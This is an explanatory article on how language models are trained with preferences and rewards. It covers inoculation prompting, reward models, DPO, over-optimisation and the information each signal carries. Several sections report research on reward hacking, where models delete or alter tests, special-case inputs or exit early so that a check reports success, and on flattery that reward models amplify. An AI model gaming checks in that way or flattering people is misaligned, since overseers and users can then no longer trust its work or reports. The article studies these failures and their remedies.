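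In their most direct test, they changed what the model expected from an instruction without changing the instruction itself. They first trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Then they trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish, using one of the two sentences as the inoculation. "You are Bob" now worked about as well against Spanish as explicitly mentioning Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals than explicitly mentioning capitals. Learned expectations therefore matter, but one success and one partial success with a 7-billion-parameter model are limited support for a general explanation.

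A competing explanation is that the model learns the bad behaviour but ties it to the instruction. Korbak and colleagues' marks for good and bad text worked this way, and an inoculation prompt could be a "bad" mark in ordinary English. Dubiński and colleagues found strong evidence that this happens. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that match Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when questions used the format from training. Of ten models trained with the inoculation "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven did so at most 1% of the time. But when the test also included the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the name back in a substantial share of answers.

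If the instruction had removed nearly all the surprise, the models would have had little left to learn, and restoring the instruction after training should have had no more effect than it had before training. So reduced surprise can't be the whole explanation here, where the instruction doesn't mention Hitler. Both mechanisms could well operate together, with the instruction reducing how much training changes the model and the model linking much of the remaining change to the instruction.

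Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues supports a role for surprise. They asked models for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and trained models on those answers, with the request as the inoculation. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, which were already fairly probable under the model, 11.6% of its later answers were misaligned under the same request, compared with 21.6% after it trained on answers from Qwen3 32B. The difference was also substantial in DeepSeek-V3.1, but Qwen3 32B didn't benefit in the same way from training on its own answers. In a further comparison with DeepSeek and Qwen3, misalignment under such cues increased with the surprisal of the training text.

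A prompt can bring back the suppressed behaviour without resembling the inoculation prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the best predictor was how similar the model's hidden states were under the two prompts, ahead of similarity in wording or meaning. That result is a correlation from two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. The problem remains when the cue is an invented word. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special quarantine token during training, but the ordinary word "sandbox" in a later prompt still raised misalignment from 21% to 38% on one set of questions and from 17% to 27% on another.

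Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues cite the company's report that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning, where the model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They suggest several reasons why it might work better there than in their own experiments. The model trains on its own answers, so the instruction can account for more of the behaviour. It also reasons in writing, which may help it attribute the bad answer to the user's request. Finally, cheating on a test may be less closely associated with malice than writing insecure code. But Anthropic tested the model without the inoculation prompt, so the 75 to 90% figure doesn't show how the model behaves when a conversation contains something similar to that prompt.

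## What preferences and rewards add, and where they go wrong

Preferences and rewards apply to a whole answer, so they can count heavily against a dangerous mistake even if it is only one word. The next-token loss can't do this. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons for training OpenAI's summarization models on human judgements and not just on human-written summaries. The next-token loss treats an important error, such as an invented fact, like an unimportant one, as in the earlier examples of synonyms and safety warnings. It also encourages the model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the poor ones, and it doesn't prepare the model to continue its own text.

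### Summaries that people preferred

The team started with GPT-3-style models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on posts from the forum Reddit, with the summaries that the posters themselves had written. Three further steps followed:

1. Paid labellers saw two summaries of the same post, written by people or by various models, and chose the better one. The published dataset contains about 65,000 such choices.
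2. The team trained a reward model to predict the choices.
3. Reinforcement learning then made the summaries that the reward model scored highly more likely.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on demonstrations. The larger feedback model did better still. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had not been trained on any.

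The feedback models wrote longer summaries, which explains about a third of the larger model's lead over its demonstration-only counterpart. After adjusting for length, labellers still preferred the larger feedback model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time. The comparison with demonstrations is also uneven, because labellers spent thousands of hours choosing between summaries and the team couldn't afford to spend as much on high-quality demonstrations. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether labellers' time is better spent choosing between summaries or writing demonstrations.

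The reward model distinguished important errors from unimportant ones. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which changes only a few words, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. They also tested whether next-token probability, under a model trained only on demonstrations, predicts which summary people prefer. On pairs of fairly good summaries from the feedback models, it matched the labellers' choice no more than half the time, which is no better than guessing. The reward models matched it 62% of the time.

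In 2022, OpenAI used the same three steps to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions of all kinds. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course, labellers received pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were.

### From a comparison to a change in the model

A reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer:

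$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Suppose the reply that asks which medicine the person is taking scores 1.5, and the one that calls a drink or two harmless scores 0.5. The formula gives the first reply a 73% chance of being preferred. Training minimises the surprisal of the judge's choice, so if the judge picked the first reply, the loss pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. A reward model therefore also learns by prediction, but it predicts the judge's choice instead of the next word.

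In the third step, Stiennon and colleagues did not maximise this score alone. They subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

When the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.69 from its score. If it scored 2.0, it ends up with 1.31 and ranks below an answer that scores 1.5 and is as likely as before. The penalty keeps the model's answers varied. It also keeps them similar to those the reward model has learned to judge.

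The model that maximises the average of R has a simple form. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the score:

$$p^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this equation backwards. Solving it for the score gives β ln(p\*/p_start) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, that term cancels, so developers can put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on the pairs without a separate reward model:

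$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. With β = 0.1, if training has doubled the probability of y_w and halved that of y_l, the loss is 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start. The loss would also be 0.63 if y_w had become half as likely and y_l an eighth as likely, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making both answers less likely, which shifts probability to answers that nobody has compared.

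### A reward of 0 or 1 is prediction on selected answers

For a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the reward is often just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward on a prompt is then the pass rate, s, and its gradient takes a familiar form:

$$\nabla_\theta s=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=s\cdot\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\ \Big|\ y\text{ correct}\Big]$$

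The expression inside the last average is the ordinary next-token update on a correct answer. So on a single prompt, the basic policy gradient points in the same direction as next-token prediction on the model's own correct answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) arrives at the same form by simplifying GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to each prompt.

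Ordinary reinforcement learning weights each prompt by s, the model's probability of answering it correctly, so a prompt that the model solves half the time counts 50 times as much as one that it solves 1% of the time. If developers instead collect the same number of correct answers for each prompt and train on those, every prompt counts equally, and the training raises the average of log s, the log-likelihood of a correct answer. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning does not maximise this likelihood.

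The bigger change from ordinary demonstrations is that the model itself wrote the text. Its own answers are already fairly probable under the model, so training on them needn't move it far. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) compared models that had learned a new task equally well by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning. Those trained by reinforcement learning kept considerably more of their earlier knowledge and abilities. How much a model forgot depended on how far its answers to the new task had moved from those of the starting model.

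Wrong answers have a weight of zero so far, but it becomes negative once the algorithm subtracts the usual baseline. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the result, for GRPO with rewards of 0 or 1, as weighted supervised learning on good and bad answers. If the answers are fresh samples from the current model, the baseline doesn't change the average direction of the update, because

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

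When the answers come from the current model, subtracting a baseline from the reward only makes the update less noisy. But developers often reuse answers from a slightly older version of the model, and then the baseline's effects no longer cancel exactly. In that case, training can keep pushing down the same wrong answers and ruin the model, because the logarithm of a probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing the wrong answers avoids this and leaves a stable form of supervised fine-tuning, weighted by reward.

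How much can selected prediction achieve without any pressure on failures? Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives an exact answer. Suppose that the model opens half of its replies about the medicine with a question and half with an immediate answer, and that people approve of 80% of the first sort and 20% of the second. The overall success rate is 50%. Among the successful replies, 80% open with a question, so after one round of perfect imitation the model does so 80% of the time, and its success rate is

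$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$$

That is an improvement of 36%. Russo proves that the relative improvement from a single choice like this always equals the variance of the success rates divided by the square of their average, here 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The relative improvement also equals a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. Perfect imitation of successes therefore never lowers the success rate, and it fails only by hardly changing anything. In Russo's example, one of two equally frequent choices succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. One round raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, a hundredth of the gain from always making the better choice.

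Each round multiplies the odds between two choices by the ratio of their success rates. In Russo's example that ratio is 1.02, so the probability of the better choice would take about 100 rounds to reach 88%. The guarantee also covers only the criterion that defined success. When rewards are graded, developers often train the model to imitate answers that score above some threshold. Russo warns that this can speed up improvement but risks optimising something other than the true aim.

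### Why the detour through a reward model helps

DPO trains on people's choices directly. The older method first fits a reward model to those choices, then uses it to score new answers. If the reward model starts from the same network and is trained on the same comparisons, its scores can't add any information about people's wishes to what the comparisons contain, and may lose some. Yet the older method usually gives better results. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

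They first proved that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model on comparisons and then using reinforcement learning produces the same language model as training on the comparisons directly. Every language model defines a reward, the logarithm of the probability it gives to an answer. If reward models can express exactly these rewards and no others, then finding the reward that best fits the comparisons is the same as finding the language model that best fits them. Reinforcement learning (with a bonus for variety in place of the drift penalty) turns a reward r into a model with probabilities proportional to eʳ. When r is the logarithm of a model's probabilities, the result is that same model. A similar proof covers DPO and the drift penalty.

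In practice the results differed. The researchers used the Reddit summaries again, with models from the Pythia family, and kept the starting models, the human comparisons and the DPO loss the same throughout. In the online version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the human comparisons picked the best and the worst as a new pair for DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to the human-written ones:

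| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Then DPO on human comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| The same, with two passes over the comparisons | 52.2 | not given |
| Demonstrations, then DPO on the reward model's pairs | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on human comparisons, then on the reward model's pairs | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The runs in the second and fourth rows used the same number of training steps and the same human feedback, but the reward model's pairs gave results about 6 points better.

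Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of using a reward model. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely changed the result, which is evidence against the idea that the extra pairs simply make the training problem easier. The advantage also persisted with uniform data, even when all the compared summaries came from one model, so it does not seem to depend on reward models being better at using varied data. Others had suggested that reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers, but in these experiments they were already better on familiar ones, which that suggestion does not explain.

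Their explanation is that judging an answer is simpler than writing one. They illustrate this with a maze, where a few examples are enough to teach someone to recognise a good route, since it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but learning to choose the right direction at every junction takes far more. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, even if they are large enough for complicated ones. The reward model can therefore learn a good rule for judging from a limited number of comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that satisfy it. With DPO, the model has to learn to write well from the comparisons alone, and the search includes many ways of writing that no simple standard would favour.

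Some evidence supports the idea that judging summaries is simpler. A reward model much smaller than the writing model was about as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of equal size, and a much larger one was no better. The explanation also predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and the researchers tested this in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few words, there is little difference between recognising a good summary and producing one. Training on the reward model's pairs after ordinary DPO raised the preference rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with a rise from 49.7% to 59.3% for full summaries.
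- **Overlap with a hidden text.** Here a summary scored higher the more words it shared, in the same order, with a human summary that the model couldn't see. To judge by this standard, the reward model would have to know the human summary, and then it could simply write it out. The score went from 0.354 to 0.352.

Both predictions came true, although each test changed more than one thing. In the second test, a reward model without access to the reference text will be inaccurate, which alone could remove the benefit. All the experiments used small, older models on one kind of task. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The explanation also predicts that the two methods should perform equally well with unlimited comparisons. That prediction remains untested, because they only reduced the number of comparisons, and the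 gap stayed at 10 to 12 points.

Lambert thinks people and models can often tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. If this is right, a limited supply of human judgements is better used to train a model that judges answers than to directly train the model that writes them. The advantage would be smaller for answers that are hard to judge, such as medical advice whose faults appear only months later.

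### Small biases and strong optimisation

A reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into a single number. Lambert points out that this number also reflects the annotators' psychology and culture, and the interface they used. Training can greatly magnify a slight bias among the annotators.

Suppose that people choose a flattering answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time. An accurate reward model will then give flattery an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often, the formula for the best model under the drift penalty gives odds of

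$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

in favour of flattery. With β = 0.05, the value that Swamy and colleagues used for DPO, the odds are about 55 to 1. The reward model has made no mistake here, but a preference of 55 to 45 has become a nearly fixed habit. Training may stop well before it reaches this point. Only with β = 1 would the model flatter people just as often as they prefer it.

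If 60% of annotators like short answers and 40% like long ones, a single score leads to short answers for almost everybody. Some patterns of preference can't be expressed as scores at all. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, then A would have to score higher than itself.

Reward models also make mistakes of their own. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The reward model had learned to favour length more than people did.

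To study over-optimisation, in which a model optimises an imperfect score too strongly, the team trained a series of models against an earlier reward model, with weaker and weaker drift penalties. At first, labellers liked the summaries better. As the penalty weakened further, the reward model's scores kept rising, but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were inversely related to people's preferences.

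A small calculation shows how quickly it can set in. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is of a bad kind that the reward model overrates by one point, and that all the others get the same score. The best model under the drift penalty then writes the bad kind this often:

| β | Factor e^(1/β) | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

A flaw that is rare in the starting model's answers can become widespread in the trained model's. Annotators who compare only the starting model's answers will rarely see the flaw, so the reward model has little chance to learn to penalize it.

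Rewards that aren't learned can fail this way too. Stiennon and colleagues also optimised ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, and quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

When a program checks the answer, a model can't increase its reward through flattery, but it can by cheating on the check, which is a form of reward hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains how this happens in training on real software. Developers collect bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects, return the code to its state before the fix, and ask the model to fix it. The reward depends on hidden tests that the original fix passes. A model can cheat by changing or deleting tests, writing special cases for the inputs that the tests use, or making the program exit early and report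 success. If the project's history is still on the computer, the model may also be able to find the original fix and copy it.

Cheating can spread through repeated selection in the same way as flattery, and it spreads faster on harder tasks. If one attempt in 1,000 cheats and always passes, while honest attempts pass 20% of the time, about three quarters of attempts are cheats after five rounds. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time, cheats take 31 rounds to reach half of all attempts. Honest attempts would probably improve in the meantime, which would slow the spread. Very hard or impossible tasks are particularly risky because only cheating earns the reward.

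*SimHack* (2026) studies this takeover in actual training runs and defines its onset as the first step where at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. The onset could not be forecast from the starting model alone, including how often it cheated before training, because the timing also depended on several parts of the training recipe and varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. The paper instead uses training runs that need less compute to predict the onset in runs that need more. The two kinds of run could differ in model size, learning rate, task order or the number of attempts per task.

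Most of these experiments use smaller open models and tasks that researchers deliberately made easy to cheat on. They show what rewards can teach, but not how often this happens in commercial training. Studying commercial models doesn't settle the matter either because, as *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, their developers keep the training recipes secret, so outsiders can't separate the effect of optimising a reward from everything else that went into a model.

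### How well the remedies work

The drift penalty is the simplest remedy for over-optimisation, and the experiments on summaries show that it can help. But it penalises every departure from the starting model by the same rule, whether it improves the output or exploits an error in the reward. With a large β, the model misses much of what it could learn from the reward, while with a small one it can still exploit the errors. Developers can find a good value only by having people, or some other independent judge, check the results.

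Fresh comparisons address the cause more directly. In Stiennon and colleagues' procedure, labellers can compare summaries from the current model, and the team can retrain the reward model before the next round of reinforcement learning. Once a trick becomes common, it appears in the comparisons and labellers can mark it down. This is expensive, and it works only for faults that people notice. A better reward model also helps, but its accuracy improves slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8. Lambert warns against relying on such figures, since a reward model's accuracy on a set of comparisons is only "a proxy for a proxy" for the quality of the language model that developers train with it.

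Developers can remove a known bias such as length from the data, as the Olmo 3 team did by matching the lengths of paired answers, but this doesn't address biases that nobody has thought to look for.

The obvious remedy for flawed automatic checks is to repair them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a set of 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model can pass by exiting before the tests run or by returning the expected values for the inputs they use. For comparison, the researchers made a version without these weaknesses and used it to train models that do not hack. Such repairs probably work best where they are possible, but somebody has to find every weakness that the model might find in many thousands of attempts.

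Other remedies try to change the model instead of the reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether good character would protect a model from learning to cheat. It gave some copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, further training meant to instil a set of rules or values. All the copies then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks that they could cheat on. They were tested on new tasks whose checks contradicted the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. Character training did not prevent the cheating. The calculation above would suggest this result, because good character may make the first cheats rarer but doesn't change how strongly the reward favours them once they occur.

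*Shallow Beliefs* describes an attempt to keep a model's cheating from spreading into broader misbehaviour, without preventing the cheating itself. The model was trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and then learned to hack. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting has the same aim and has worked better, at least by Anthropic's account of its own training, but it does not stop the cheating either.

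## How much usable information each signal carries

A reward is one number for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, while next-token prediction has a correct token at every position. Reinforcement learning more than doubled Olmo 3.1's score on the 2025 AIME, even though counting bits suggests it should be an extremely slow way to learn. Part of the explanation is that the two signals carry information about different things.

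### Bits per token

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a 2025 essay from the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI, estimates the gap in information between the two signals. In next-word prediction, GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so an untrained model can gain at most about 16 bits from each one. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to an estimated 3 bits or so late in pretraining, when it can also use the context.

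As a rough check, the essay assumes that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters, which can store about 30 trillion bits, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. That also comes to 3 bits per token. The match, which the essay describes as surprisingly close, is weak evidence because storage capacity is not the same as information learned.

In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit, however long the answer is. The first version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and a version from May 2025 wrote about 23,000. With an answer of 10,000 tokens, the model gains at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. The essay's guess for long software tasks is a million tokens per attempt, which would make the ratio three million. Generating those tokens is also slower than reading them, because the model has to write them one at a time.

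These figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and Oxford AIGI warns against reading too much into them. A reward with partial credit can carry more than one bit, though probably only a few that a model could use. Bits also differ in value, since much of the internet consists of things like the exact wording of a hasty comment. The 3 bits per token also include unpredictable details such as batch numbers, which wouldn't make a model better at giving advice.

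### An apparent advantage for rewards

A simpler comparison uses a question whose answer is a single token. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p. If training shows it the answer, the surprisal is −log₂ p. If training only marks the model's own guess as right or wrong, the average information is the entropy of that verdict:

$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

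| Probability of the right answer | Bits when the answer is shown | Bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.00018 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 0.081 |

When a model almost never succeeds, showing it the answer provides about 92,000 times as much information as a reward does. When its probability of success is above one half, the reward appears to provide more.

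A verdict can't carry more information on average than the correct answer, because anyone who sees the answer also knows whether the guess was correct. The table seems to show otherwise because its columns measure different things. The third column averages over both verdicts, including the rare, surprising failure, while the second covers only the case in which the correct answer is the one the model predicted.

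For a fair comparison, both columns should average over everything the model considers possible. Suppose it gives answer i the probability pᵢ and guesses answer j. The average information from seeing the correct answer is then

$$\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}=H(p_j)+(1-p_j)\,H_{\text{others}}$$

where H_others is the model's remaining uncertainty about which answer is right once it knows that its guess was wrong. The first term on the right is exactly what the reward supplies. The second can't be negative, so a shown answer is never less informative on average.

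With two possible answers, the second term is zero and the two signals carry the same amount of information, since "wrong" identifies the right answer. With three answers whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, seeing the correct one gives 1.49 bits on average. A verdict on the likeliest guess gives 1 bit, and a verdict on a guess sampled from the model's probabilities gives 0.91. If the model is 99% sure of one answer and divides the remaining 1% equally among a thousand alternatives, seeing the correct answer gives 0.18 bits and a verdict on the likeliest guess gives 0.081.

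So the apparent advantage of rewards at high pass rates comes from the choice of formula. Their disadvantage at low pass rates is real.

The argument assumes that each question has one right answer. If a demonstration responds to the question about alcohol by asking which medicine the person takes, it doesn't show whether a different reply would also have been good. A score for that other reply can provide that information.

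### Thirteen trained parameters

Counting the bits in a signal does not show how many a model needs. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by limiting how many values training could adjust. Its method, TinyLoRA, is an extreme form of LoRA. The correction to each weight matrix combines the strongest directions already in that matrix in fixed random ways. Training adjusts only a few coefficients, which many matrices share, and thirteen of them take up 26 bytes.

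They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the school word problems of GSM8K, by reinforcement learning in one set of runs and by supervised fine-tuning in another:

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (stated baseline) | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that the loss pushes the model to store every feature of a demonstration, because the demonstration doesn't show which ones matter. With a reward, only the relevant features correlate with success, so the effects of the others cancel out over many new answers.

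But the size of the gain on GSM8K is in doubt. In the paper's main table, which covers training on harder problems, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training with 13 parameters. In that table, 76.0% is the starting score of a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. If 88.2% is also the right baseline for the first experiment, reinforcement learning gained about 3 points instead of 15, and fine-tuning on demonstrations made the model worse. The experiments may have used different prompts, so the different baselines don't prove a mistake.

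An independent test gives more reason for caution. In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) measured the same model at 90.9% before training, and training 1 to 16 parameters with reinforcement learning added at most 0.4 points. They slightly simplified the method and stopped answers at 1,024 tokens, while the original GSM8K experiment allowed 4,096. Morris and colleagues think their own gains may come partly from the model learning to write longer answers, which the shorter limit could have prevented.

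Tiny updates did help models that had more to gain. For Qwen2.5-7B before instruction training, an update with 4 parameters raised the score on MATH competition problems by 6.9 points, one with 256 raised it by 16.9, and an ordinary LoRA update with 81 million raised it by 28.5. These scores come from answers sampled in proportion to the model's probabilities. On Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models of similar size, updates with up to 4 parameters added at most 1.9 points.

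Kulkarni and colleagues also scored the models when they always wrote their most likely next token, which helps show what the small updates changed. On GSM8K, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.9% when sampling and 88.0% when always writing the most likely token. Reinforcement learning with 256 parameters raised the sampling score by 15.6 points and the other score by 0.2. Most of the gain therefore came from the model more consistently writing tokens to which it already gave the highest probability.

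With so few parameters, the researchers didn't need gradients. In their alternative method, a search program tries settings of the parameters, counts how many problems the model solves with each, and uses the counts to choose the next setting. On a small mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, tuning two numbers in this way raised the GSM8K score by 27.3 points. Part of the improvement came from stopping a loop in which the model repeated itself, which two numbers can do even though they can't contain instructions for arithmetic.

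This supports a suggestion by Morris and colleagues that the network already holds the knowledge and training mainly changes the style. They also note that their results cover only mathematics, and that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

### Many bits about the wrong target

These results fit a broader argument that a few relevant bits may be enough to teach a base model the wanted behaviour if it is already close to it. Next-token prediction supplies many bits, but most concern the exact wording of documents, and nobody wants the predictions for their own sake. The few bits in a reward concern whether the model did what the trainer asked.

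A small calculation shows when the irrelevant bits do harm. Suppose that one choice between two words decides whether an answer is correct, while many other choices, such as "big" or "large", make no difference. The model starts undecided between the two options everywhere, so half of its answers are correct. We can train it in three ways and add up the pushes on each choice, as long as they are too small to have changed its probabilities much:

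| Training text | Total push on the decisive choice | Typical total on one irrelevant choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of its own answers, weighted by reward minus the average | 25 | 2.5, in a random direction |
| Only the correct ones among 100 of its own answers | 25 | 3.5, in a random direction |
| 100 correct answers by a writer with different habits | 50 | 30, towards the writer's habit |

In the first row, correct answers have a weight of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5, so each answer pushes the decisive choice by 0.25 in the right direction. The pushes on an irrelevant choice are just as strong, but their direction is random, so they mostly cancel. In the third row, the writer prefers one option in each irrelevant pair 80% of the time. The model would have to learn thousands of these preferences along with the one choice that matters, and a correction with 13 parameters is too small to store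 them all.

The reward also contains noise. If an answer has 10,000 irrelevant choices, the random pushes on them add up to a combined movement of about 250 after 100 answers, ten times the push on the decisive choice. The useful push grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the random movement grows only with the square root of that number, so the two are equal after 10,000 answers.

In this example, the harm comes mainly from using another writer's text, and much less from computing a loss on every token. Morris and colleagues changed both factors at once in their experiment. The model did not write their demonstrations, and they acknowledge that training it on its own outputs might have produced different results.

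Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, offer some evidence that a small correction to a model can make good use of a dense signal if the signal applies to the model's own text. They first used reinforcement learning to train a teacher with a LoRA correction. A student with a much smaller TinyLoRA correction then wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities at every token. On mathematics, the student earned 10% higher rewards on average than a TinyLoRA model trained directly on rewards for the same number of steps. But the teacher had learned what to prefer from rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward is unnecessary.

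A training signal that carries only a few bits of information about one task may also do little to improve the model on others. Oxford AIGI expects reinforcement learning to produce deep ability in the areas that developers choose, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared as pretraining grew. This is a hypothesis that the essay doesn't test.

### Training on a model's own successes

The second row of the table gives a reason to doubt that predicting every token hides the useful signal in noise. The useful signal is the same as in the first row, and the noise is only 1.4 times as large. If the noise did hide the signal, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers should do clearly worse than reinforcement learning. The second row also agrees with the link between a reward of 0 or 1 and prediction on selected answers.

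Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran a controlled comparison. The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and then report a count, sum or median. In the simpler method, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 192 answers to each training problem, a program kept the correct ones, and the model trained on them. The other method was GRPO, which ran for 300 steps and used fresh answers at each, eight per problem. "Selected" problems are those the base model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. The table gives the percentage of new problems solved, from a starting score of 67.3%:

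| Training | Easy problems | Mixed problems | Selected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own correct answers, collected once | 65.9 | 69.6 | 66.9 |
| Own correct answers, collected in three rounds | not run | not run | 70.1 |
| GRPO | 74.3 | 78.8 | 77.8 |

GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher than fine-tuning on successes, even though Chaudhry tuned only the fine-tuning, with 27 trial runs. Noise from irrelevant tokens need not be the reason. On the selected problems, collecting new answers three times instead of once closed about 30% of the gap, and GRPO collected them 300 times. GRPO also learned from failures. Easy problems dominated the collected answers, and only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers to the mixed set were for hard problems, where GRPO had most of its advantage. The experiment can't separate these causes, and it covers one artificial task and one model.

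The difference was smaller in other experiments. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that a method that trains only on correct answers was competitive with GRPO. It attributes GRPO's main advantage to discarding problems where every answer was wrong. Fine-tuning on successes is therefore not always much worse, and when it is, old training answers are at least part of the reason.

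Some of what a reward teaches can also be very simple. Chaudhry trained one model with a reward for finishing and stating a final answer, whether or not it was correct. Its accuracy on sampled answers rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, while GRPO with the proper reward reached 70.1% to 77.1%. When the model always chose its most likely next token, this format reward lowered its accuracy from 67.3% to 63.7%. Learning the format can explain much of the gain on sampled answers, but not the improvement in the table.

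### Why a reward needs a model that sometimes succeeds

A reward can't strengthen a correct answer that the model never writes. At a pass rate of 0.00001, it takes about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. GRPO also learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores. Here is how often a group of eight independent attempts contains both passes and failures:

| Pass rate | Average bits per attempt | Groups with both passes and failures |
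|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 50% | 1 | 99% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 7.7% |

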